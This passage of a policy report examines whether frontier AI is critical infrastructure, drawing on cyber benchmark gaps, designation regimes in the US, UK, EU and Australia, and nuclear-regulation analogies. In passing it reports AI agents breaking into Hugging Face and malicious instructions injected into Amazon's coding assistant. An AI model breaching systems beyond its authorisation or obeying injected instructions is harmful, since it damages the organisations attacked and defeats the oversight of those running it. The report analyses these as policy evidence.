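Those are counts of flaws, not of attacks prevented, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Attackers can exploit that delay. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an October test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The repairs were public but had not yet reached users. A country that uses the best model to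 find flaws but installs repairs slowly might gain very little.

There is much less public evidence about defence. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses suggests that the armed forces value its models, but it doesn't show how the models have affected any operation. When OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders for a study of AI and international security, a central theme was "deep technical uncertainty". AI's future characteristics are still unclear enough that people can defend incompatible predictions about deterrence and military force. For now, the view that a small lead may matter most in defence is a forecast.

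In research, OpenAI's June policy paper describes early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If the effect is large, frontier models are on the critical path, because a delay to one model delays all its successors. However, OpenAI is describing its own field and claims only early signs.

AI adoption is easier to measure than its economic results. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of federal workers are using AI or planning to, and that more than $500 billion has gone into new American AI data centres. Neither figure measures output or profit. The first combines people who only plan to use AI with those who already rely on it, and the second reflects what companies hope to earn. Adoption on this scale makes large economic effects plausible, but it doesn't show whether a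 firm with the newest model produces more than a firm with the previous one.

### AI inside infrastructure

The case for dependence would be much stronger if power and water companies could no longer operate without AI. After a year of research, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn needs power, water and telecommunications, so a failure on either side could spread to the other.

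They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. They think the stakes are higher now. A model failure at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, but the power might go out if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. They want operators and governments to build in safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

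The mechanism is convincing, and the point about displaced workers is probably the most important because it explains how slack disappears. But Pendleton and colleagues write about AI in general. A grid operator might forecast demand with a small specialised model on its own computers, which an order against a hosted frontier model would not affect.

Reports from the industries themselves mostly describe AI doing supporting tasks. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) found electricity companies using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Results that are uneven or that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. techUK, a British technology trade body, lists similar uses in energy, water and transport in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. It asks the government to map where operators have deployed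 AI and who is responsible for it, which suggests that no adequate map exists.

Even so, New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and sees a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor its effect on physical operations. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company, so he has a commercial interest in giving this warning, but it fits with what the Australian operators told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues about unofficial use. Infrastructure companies are probably coming to depend on AI, but there is little evidence yet that they depend on frontier models.

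### How much worse the substitute is

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by four months on average. Epoch measured a gap of eight points, more than the roughly five that a four-month lag would imply at the top score's recent growth rate of about 14 points a year.

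The most likely explanation is that the calculation assumes steady progress, while the frontier advances in jumps. If a company releases a much better model in May, an open model that matches January's best is four months behind but trails by the whole jump in capability. Epoch AI found the same pattern earlier, when a three-month lag came with a gap of about seven points instead of the three and a half the calculation gives. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so describing the substitute as four months behind overstates its capability.

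How much users lose also depends on how much disappears at once. The table below uses Epoch's scores for models available in spring 2026. It starts from GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, and leaves out Anthropic's restricted Mythos models.

| What users lose | Best model left | Its score | Points lost | Progress lost, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 1.6 | About 6 weeks |
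| Every OpenAI model | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | About 10 weeks |
| Every US hosted model | Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6 to 7 months |

The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so the losses in the top two rows may not be real. Losing every American hosted model lowers the score several times as much and leaves users with Chinese models that some governments won't allow on their networks. Even then, users would still have models roughly as capable as the best systems of late 2025, when nobody thought the country was helpless.

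The June order removed a model that was further ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page with data from 17 June, compares models on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 scored 60, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. GLM-5.2 reached its level only 3.4 months after the first closed model did, so a short lag in time again coincided with a large gap in scores.

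General scores also hide thresholds, which matter most in cyber security. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers also gave it 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, on an average of 20 of them, while Kimi K3 never did. A model that is fairly good at the earlier steps is not enough for an agency that needs this ability.

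The cyber gap between open-weight and frontier models looks modest when measured in time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on cyber ranges. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Epoch's October estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although some of the difference may arise because outside hosts run the open models badly.

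A substitute can be useful without being as good as a frontier model. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A better model might have helped more, but nobody ran that comparison. In AISI's tests, a full range attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The cheaper model may be the better choice for a defender with thousands of routine checks to run.

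So the margin is large for the hardest cyber work and uncertain or small for most other uses. This supports the claim that national power depends on frontier AI in one field, cyber, at least for now.

### How many suppliers, and how fast a recovery

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in a report that the whole AI sector should count as critical infrastructure. According to SC Media's summary, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group's reasons are that public and private services are already interwoven with AI and that an attack on one part could spread through several industries. The group also considers the concentration of frontier companies and computing power in the United States a supply risk.

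Frontier AI is concentrated, but more by country than by company. In Epoch's spring scores, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are within about four points of each other, so a customer who loses one of these suppliers has three others. But all four are American, and one government could restrict them all with the same kind of order. A Danish ministry that fears being cut off by Washington is therefore more exposed than an American bank that falls out with its supplier.

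The most capable AI may have only one supplier, but usually not for long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish an AISI range, on 7 April. OpenAI released the second, GPT-5.5, about two weeks later, on 23 April. By the summer, four closed models on public release had finished The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges. Kimi K3, which the open-weight developer Moonshot released on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, finished it in only one of ten attempts.

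Companies release new frontier models frequently. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, counted about eighteen frontier releases in eight months. According to a tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between one leading company's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A user who loses one model can expect another good one within weeks, unless whatever removed the first also stops the next.

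An order aimed at one flaw in one product leaves rivals free to replace that product, but an order against every model above some level of capability would also block the replacements. Cutting off all American hosted models might even slow progress in open-weight models, whose developers may rely partly on distilling the hosted ones to keep up.

Switching takes time even when a good replacement exists. A company has to test the new model on the tasks it will perform, adjust the software around it and satisfy auditors. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility would struggle to check that a replacement behaved the same way. Recovery is quickest where people still know how to do the job, which is why Pendleton and colleagues worry about displaced workers.

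The June outage can't show how long recovery takes, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and hardly anyone could have built an essential service around it. It was also the mildest kind of loss in the table, so it is almost no evidence of what would happen if a country lost a supplier or access to another country's models altogether. The security teams in Project Glasswing would be a better test, since partners had been working with Mythos models since the spring. If their weekly count of newly found flaws fell sharply in June and recovered in July, that would show what the model was contributing.

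### The case that the frontier matters less

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that a lead in AI capability quickly becomes a lead in national power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products, and they expect this last stage to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. On this view, a country gains more from getting its hospitals and ministries to use adequate models than from having the best model for four extra months.

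Jackson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND. He describes AI competition as a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning gains minus losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are normal in complex technological systems. A country that copes well with repeated AI failures could therefore overtake the country that built the best model first. Jackson supports this with scenarios, which show only that it is possible.

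AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* questions the motives behind the view that AI is essential to American prosperity and dominance, arguing that this view brings AI companies government patronage. That is a good reason to check OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims against outside tests. But a company can profit from a true claim, and AISI doesn't share the companies' commercial incentive because it doesn't sell models.

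In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal argues that the disagreement depends on how the technology develops. Many leaders of AI companies expect performance to keep rising predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, he writes, AI that surpasses people in every field could arrive within three to five years and transform geopolitics. A lead of a few months might then be decisive, because the leader could use its AI to build the next one faster. If progress is more ordinary, followers have time to catch up, and skill in using AI matters more.

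The measurements don't clearly show followers falling steadily further behind, as they should be if the leaders' advantage were already compounding. Epoch estimated the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI found the cyber lag narrowing over roughly the same period, and Epoch's later cyber estimate is at the longer end of AISI's range. This is modest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though the comparisons may not include the best models that companies keep private.

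Security specialists make a more practical objection, that most organisations neglect simpler protections. At a panel in December, Rocky Campione, former chief information officer of the US Energy Department, urged agencies to concentrate on basic cyber hygiene, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. His experience lends support to the common belief that basic failings explain most break-ins, but he did not give a count of intrusions that would prove it. The panel also discussed a recent nationwide halt to American air traffic, which the transportation secretary blamed on a badly configured router.

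Others who take AI attacks very seriously give much the same advice. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict control over who can log in, and thorough logging. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, lists stronger baseline security among its three areas for action, alongside AI-enabled defence. An operator that has left known flaws unrepaired for a year will gain more from repairing them than from using a better model to find new ones. But AISI's tests resemble neglected networks, so frontier models make neglect more dangerous. That strengthens the hazard argument for controlling frontier AI more than it strengthens the dependence argument.

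### Strategic assets and infrastructure

A strategic asset, such as a machine that breaks an enemy's codes, gives a state an edge over its rivals. Such a machine loses most of its value if the enemy gets one too or changes its ciphers. Infrastructure is something that people cannot do without, such as a city's water supply, which is worth just as much if every neighbouring city also has one.

In 2026, the most capable cyber models fit the description of strategic assets. They do things their substitutes can't, few companies have them, and the advantage fades within months as others catch up. The AI that clerks and engineers use every day is becoming more like infrastructure, but several companies supply it and much of the work doesn't need a frontier model. If a politician argues for guaranteed access to Mythos 5 because a hospital uses AI, they are using evidence about everyday AI to support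 a claim about a strategic asset. An ally may still have good reasons to want that access, since its networks face the same attackers, but they are the same reasons allies share intelligence or weapons.

A strategic asset can become infrastructure. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and deliberately made the public signal less accurate until 2000. Phone networks and banks now rely on GPS for precise timing, and many would struggle to work without it. Frontier AI could become infrastructure in the same way, and benchmark scores would give little warning. Better signs would be a utility that no longer employs anyone who can forecast demand without AI, or a hospital that has stopped practising how to work with the model switched off.

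## What designating AI as critical infrastructure would change

If the United States designated AI as critical infrastructure, AI companies would get more help and attention from federal agencies but few new duties. Designation alone would not give officials the power to license a model's release or shut it down.

### What a designated sector receives

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, dams, financial services and information technology. The president sets the list by directive, most recently in a 2024 national security memorandum. Each sector has at least one lead federal agency, which studies the sector's risks, passes on warnings and works with companies on security. The Treasury leads for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland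 Security, leads for eight sectors, including information technology and communications.

Designation mainly gives a company higher priority for federal help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence as forms of this help, which is often free.

Designation also gives companies a private forum for discussing security problems with officials. A power company that has found a weakness in its control systems will not want to describe it at a public meeting, so the Department of Homeland Security ran a system of councils where operators and officials could meet privately. The Trump administration abolished that system in 2025, which drew a backlash from operators (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in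 July 2026 with an initial term of two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

Taking part is voluntary, and so is following most of a lead agency's recommendations. Binding rules come from separate statutes, which can lapse while the designation stays in place. In July 2023, Congress let the law behind CISA's security rules for high-risk chemical plants expire. CISA could no longer enforce those rules, although chemicals remained one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

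The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is the statute most likely to matter to AI developers. It requires covered organisations to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, and it leaves CISA to define "covered" by rule. CISA's 2024 draft rule would have covered almost any company in a critical sector that was larger than a small business. A large AI developer sells software, so it may already belong to the information technology sector. Designating AI separately would remove that doubt, but it might not add much to what the developer has to do.

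If AI had been the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still have sent Anthropic the same letter, because his powers came from export law. Anthropic's customers would have had no right to be notified. A lead agency could not have stopped Lutnick, though it might have been able to tell him which utilities used Fable 5.

### The case for a seventeenth sector

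In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* called on the president to create an AI sector. The sector would include every organisation, facility and technology whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. This covers the models and their weights, the data centres that run them, the factories that make their chips and the platforms that deliver the models to customers. Even a power line would count if it was part of an AI data centre's own supply.

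The group bases its argument on four criteria that CISA proposed after Congress ordered a review of the sectors:

1. The sector's assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disruption would be debilitating.
3. Existing rules do not adequately manage the sector's risks.
4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The report makes a good case on the third criterion. AI companies face unusual attacks, such as the theft of weights and the poisoning of training data, and no regulator is responsible for these across the industry. Many products also depend on models built by a few companies, so one compromised model could make all the products that use it vulnerable. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, Q, through an extension with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run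 only because they contained a syntax error.

The evidence on the second criterion is weaker. The report cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week, but frequent use doesn't show that they depend on it. Many of the report's examples from banking and energy involve specialised systems that don't need a frontier model, such as the fraud detection banks have run for more than a decade. The military examples, which include real-time targeting in Iran, come closer to showing dependence on advanced models, though the report doesn't say how the operations would have gone without them.

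CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy as possible critical infrastructure sectors, but the 2024 memorandum added neither. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI is different because it lacks a regulator and has risks of its own, whereas other agencies already regulated space and the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive. But officials also said that space was already so embedded in "many different sectors" that a separate one made no sense. The group's main argument for designating AI is that it is embedded in many sectors, so this precedent counts against designation more than the group admits.

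According to CyberScoop, the group wants CISA to lead the new sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, said the lead agency must be able to coordinate across government because AI will be so common in finance, energy and public services. CISA already does this for problems that cross sectors.

The lead agency would work with industry on security standards and identify the AI companies whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could. The lead agency could also coordinate faster permits for new facilities and the use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct some industrial production for national defence, though the president has those powers whether or not AI is a designated sector.

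The group wants Congress to have CISA audit AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the companies. In the group's press release, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice adds that CISA and the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, should develop the standards together. The proposal is mostly about protecting AI from attackers. Better protection of model weights would reduce the risk that a thief could run a stolen model without safeguards, but it would not stop a paying customer from using a jailbreak.

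### Overlap, cost and large firms

One objection to an AI sector is that it would overlap with existing sectors. Software and cloud services belong to information technology, and the cables between data centres belong to communications. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to be covered one day, perhaps through those two sectors. ANCHOR-CI already allows CISA's director to add individual companies to an existing sector, so OpenAI or Anthropic could get a seat without a new presidential memorandum. Adding companies this way would cost little and could happen quickly, but it would not create an agency team that specialises in stolen weights or poisoned data.

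Hayden also predicts a fight over who would lead, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have shaped much of the administration's AI policy. He recalls similar battles over space. A new sector might therefore spend its first years settling who was in charge. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects leading AI companies to be designated eventually, but warns against telling a new sector to "function like the other 16 sectors", because those sectors work so differently from one another.

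Compliance could be expensive, although designation alone would add little to the cost. Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, writing in SC Media, supports designating AI now but does not want a "regulatory hammer" that slows its use. He argues that rigid checklists go out of date almost immediately and that companies should prepare to recover from attacks as well as prevent them. Rubrik sells data recovery, so it would benefit if companies followed his advice, but he is right that a detailed rule about this year's models would soon be outdated.

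Designation might also entrench the largest firms. OpenAI could spread the cost of an audit over billions of dollars in revenue, while a new developer might have to postpone a model to pay for one. If officials also gave the biggest companies early threat intelligence and faster permits, customers would end up with fewer suppliers and depend more on each one. Congress could limit the harm by applying binding duties only to firms above a certain size, but the large firms would still have better access to officials.

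### CISA's focus on particular assets

CISA, the agency that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants in charge, has been moving away from a focus on broad sectors. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, wants to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm, such as grid connections and health care databases. He has also rejected calls to label AI as critical infrastructure. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he said that the things that make AI work, such as data centres and communications, "are probably critical", but he regards AI itself as derived from them.

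That distinction doesn't settle the matter, because a service can be vital even if it depends on another one. Phone networks depend on electricity, yet communications is a critical sector because people would suffer if the phones stopped, even while the power stayed on. Similarly, a model could fail while its data centre ran normally.

Andersen's call to identify particular systems is easier to defend. If a hospital could not triage patients without a certain model, officials could identify that model as a critical system and back it up. Declaring all AI critical would put it in the same category as a program that writes advertising copy. CISA has tried the narrower approach with the Army, in a programme that moved from designating whole organisations to protecting specific military capabilities (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience*).

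CISA adopted this approach more generally on 26 October 2026 in a strategy called *CISA 2030*. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that the agency will put its resources into infrastructure whose disruption would have the most serious consequences, and will help the White House build a national register of risks. The sectors remain, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* lists support for their lead agencies among CISA's aims. Geller's *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (2026) reports that the strategy mentions AI only briefly, but Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) notes that it gives CISA a part in securing new technologies, including "superintelligence".

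### The administration's latest position

The White House has preferred voluntary cooperation. At the end of September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Executive Order 14434, announced that day, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order places no obligations on private parties. But it requires a presidential adviser to draft a new statutory definition within 60 days, which Congress would then have to pass. The statute on critical infrastructure doesn't mention AI, so a new definition would not by itself add AI to the list of sectors.

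CISA may not have enough influence to lead an AI sector anyway. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that public discussions of the president's new task force had left CISA out. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. Yet an executive order had given CISA AI work in June, and Andersen described plans at the time to work with frontier developers and widen agencies' access to their models (MeriTalk, *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*). This kind of cooperation evidently doesn't depend on designation.

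The government's most recent statement, on 2 December 2026, promised to bring together AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers "and our critical infrastructure providers", as quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). This suggests that officials still see AI companies as partners of critical infrastructure rather than part of it. But the wording is weak evidence, because it also separates cloud providers from critical infrastructure, even though information technology has long been one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

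### The United Kingdom

Laws in Britain, the European Union and Australia place duties on particular suppliers, so they give a better idea of what regulation would require of an AI developer.

Britain began with a designation much like an American one. Ministers designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gave operators a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the national cyber agency. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose binding duties on data centres above a certain size.

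Britain has not specifically designated frontier AI developers as critical infrastructure, but some may already have duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Those regulations apply to cloud computing services, defined as services that give access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A hosted model sold to businesses might fit that description. If it does, the developer must register with the Information Commissioner, take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

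A regulator could designate a developer as a "critical supplier" under the bill only if the developer supplied a regulated organisation directly and its failure would do enough harm. Anthropic could meet this test if a hospital trust built its records system on Claude. It probably would not if a water company's staff used a writing assistant built on Claude, because Anthropic would be supplying the assistant's maker rather than the water company. A designated developer would have to give initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and meet security duties that ministers would set later.

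The bill would also let the technology secretary direct regulated organisations to take particular steps against a threat to national security. That power is meant for defending networks from compromise, so a minister would have difficulty using it to justify an order to withdraw a model for its ability to write attack code.

### The European Union's rules for finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers technology suppliers to banks, insurers and other financial firms. European supervisors designate a supplier as critical after considering how many important firms rely on it, whether they use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors update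 the list every year, so an AI developer could join it if enough banks came to depend on its models.

A designated developer would have to answer supervisors' questions, admit inspectors and say within 60 days whether it would follow their recommendations. A developer based outside the EU would have to set up a subsidiary there within a year if financial firms were to keep using its services. Supervisors can impose daily fines on a company that withholds information, but they cannot order it to stop supplying a model. As a last resort, national authorities can tell a bank to suspend its use of the supplier, but the model would stay available to everyone else.

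DORA also affects developers that are not on the list. A bank that uses a hosted model for a critical function needs a contract with notice periods and a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running. OpenAI, which no supervisor has designated, could therefore have to promise a German bank continued service during a transition.

### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act gives the government the strongest powers of the three. But many services in the data storage or processing sector, where a hosted model would most likely fall, have no duties under the Act. Broadly, duties apply only if the asset is in Australia and the operator knowingly provides the service to a government or handles business-critical data for another critical infrastructure operator. A model running in Virginia therefore falls outside the Act. If it ran in Sydney for a federal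 department, the Act might apply, though the duties could fall on the cloud company.

A developer that did have them would have to register its asset, report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and, in most cases, keep a written programme for managing risks. If a serious incident threatened the asset and the developer would not or could not respond, the government could direct it to act. For a cyber incident, the home affairs minister could also send in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, if the prime minister and the defence minister agreed. Its staff could work on the developer's computers and disconnect them from a network.

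The minister has a separate power to order an operator to do something or stop doing it if there is a risk to security and the domestic intelligence service has made an adverse assessment. This is the closest power in these infrastructure laws to a shutdown order. It would be much less useful for keeping a foreign model available. If Canberra had ordered Anthropic to restore Fable 5 to Australians in June 2026, the company would have risked prosecution in the United States by obeying.

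## The comparison with nuclear regulation

Infrastructure laws give officials little power over a model that is dangerous when it works as intended. Nuclear law is designed to control that kind of danger, and it covers power stations that people also depend on. Several proposals for controlling frontier AI therefore borrow from it.

### Who makes the comparison

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, develops the comparison most fully. The US government sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards, and the framework would create a similar scale for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The federal standards institute NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the security and health agencies would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners with full access to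 facilities and models would then work inside the leading companies, as they do at big banks and nuclear plants. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability. The document names no author, so nobody can check its claim to draw on "decades of national security expertise" against a person's or an organisation's record.

Other proposals each borrow one part of nuclear control. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for compulsory incident reporting, grouping frontier AI with civilian nuclear power and aviation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put mandatory testing of frontier models under the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier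 AI*. Senator Maria Cantwell wants a secure channel with China "like the Soviet era red phone", MeriTalk reports in *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

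A hotline and an inspectorate like the IAEA need separate tests, because a hotline works if both governments answer it, while an inspectorate needs something its inspectors can count.

### How the United States controls a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A company needs an NRC licence to run a power reactor, so it has to show that the plant is safe before it can sell any electricity. It submits an analysis of how the plant would cope with, say, a burst pipe or a loss of power. NRC engineers check the analysis, and people whose interests the plant affects can ask for a hearing. A licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it.

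The licence contains shutdown rules. Its technical specifications list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If an emergency pump fails, the operators may have a few days to repair it, and must shut the reactor down if they can't. No federal official has to order the shutdown, because the company accepted the rule in advance.

The NRC also stations resident inspectors on site, normally at least two inspectors at each operating plant. They have offices there, visit the control room and read the maintenance records. The NRC has traditionally moved them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the company that runs the plant.

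If all this fails, the NRC can order a plant to shut down. Under its rule on orders, 10 C.F.R. 2.202, it must set out the violations or hazardous conditions that justify the order and tell the company how to demand a hearing. The order can take effect immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it or if the violation was wilful, but the NRC must then also explain the urgency. The company can ask for a quick ruling that the order rests on suspicion or error rather than adequate evidence, but the reactor stays off in the meantime.

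### Peach Bottom, 1987

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987, the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. It opened an investigation and began watching every shift. In an information notice to other plants that May, the NRC reported that control-room staff, including supervisors, had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. Shift managers either knew or should have known.

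On 31 March, a week after the tip, the NRC ordered the company to shut down the one Peach Bottom reactor that was running and to keep both off. A reactor's safety case depends on alert people responding when something goes wrong, and the NRC could no longer assume that they would. It didn't base the order on any equipment failure.

Before Philadelphia Electric could restart the reactors, the NRC had to approve its plan for making operators do their jobs properly. The first plan did not satisfy the NRC because it dealt poorly with failings among senior management. The company replaced its top executives and retrained its staff. The commissioners allowed the first reactor to restart in April 1989, and the second followed later that year.

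The NRC could keep Peach Bottom shut for two years because other plants on the regional grid kept customers supplied. The plant's co-owners still sued over the cost of replacement power. Lutnick's June 2026 letter took effect as quickly as the NRC's order, but it contained much less information about the danger.

### The power to keep a plant running

Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the government stop a reactor or force it to run. When Congress declares a war or national emergency, the NRC may suspend any licence if it judges this necessary to the "common defense and security". On the same ground, it may take back nuclear material, order a licensed plant to operate, or send people in to operate it. The government must pay just compensation for damage caused by taking the material or running the plant.

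Only Congress can make the declaration, so the national emergencies that presidents regularly declare to impose sanctions would not be enough. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it passed the Act. Section 108 is therefore a reserve power, and it is better evidence of how legislators thought than of how such an order would work in practice.

Section 188 also applies in peacetime. If the NRC revokes a plant's licence but finds that the public still needs the plant, it may take possession and keep it operating, after consulting the relevant utility regulator. Congress evidently recognised that a company could be unfit to run a facility the public needed.

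The same could happen with AI. If hospitals came to rely on a model whose developer proved reckless, officials might choose to put somebody else in charge of it rather than switch it off. They would need people who could run the model safely, and most of those people would probably work for the developer. Changing the operator also wouldn't solve the problem if the model itself were dangerous.

### Tarapur and the fuel bank

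In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to Tarapur, an American-built power station north of Bombay, and India agreed to run the station only on that fuel. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a different reactor. Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which, after a grace period, barred fuel exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that did not accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused to accept them and insisted that the United States honor the 1963 agreement.

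The NRC, which also licenses nuclear exports, declined to approve two fuel shipments to India in May 1980. President Carter authorised them the next month in Executive Order 12218. Congress could still block the shipments if both houses objected. The House objected by a wide margin, but the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the United States and India settled the dispute by agreeing that France would supply the fuel instead.

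The thirty-year promise to supply India with fuel became doubtful after fifteen years because the supplier's legislature had changed the conditions. But a reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, and fuel can be stored, so diplomats had several years to find another supplier. Anthropic's foreign customers, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 within hours.

Governments later tried to make such promises more dependable. In its 2008 nuclear agreement with India, the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies still failed, to work with countries such as France and Russia to restore them.

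The IAEA went further and bought its own reserve of low-enriched uranium, which it keeps at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The first delivery arrived in October 2019. The reserve was designed to hold up to 90 tonnes, about enough for one full load of a large reactor. A country can buy from it if a disruption has cut off its supply and neither the market nor another government can help. The country must also have accepted full IAEA safeguards, and the agency must have found no diversion of material.

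India would not have qualified for the fuel bank in 1980 because the bank requires full safeguards, which India had refused. The bank protects a country that follows the rules if its supplier fails to deliver, but it doesn't help a country whose dispute with its supplier is about the rules.

A similar reserve for AI would be harder to make useful. Enriched uranium from France can replace enriched uranium from America, and it keeps for decades. A stored copy of a frontier model would still run after a year, but it would be well behind newer models. It would also need a data centre to run, just as the uranium in Oskemen needs a factory to turn it into fuel rods.

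### Scarce material and copyable weights

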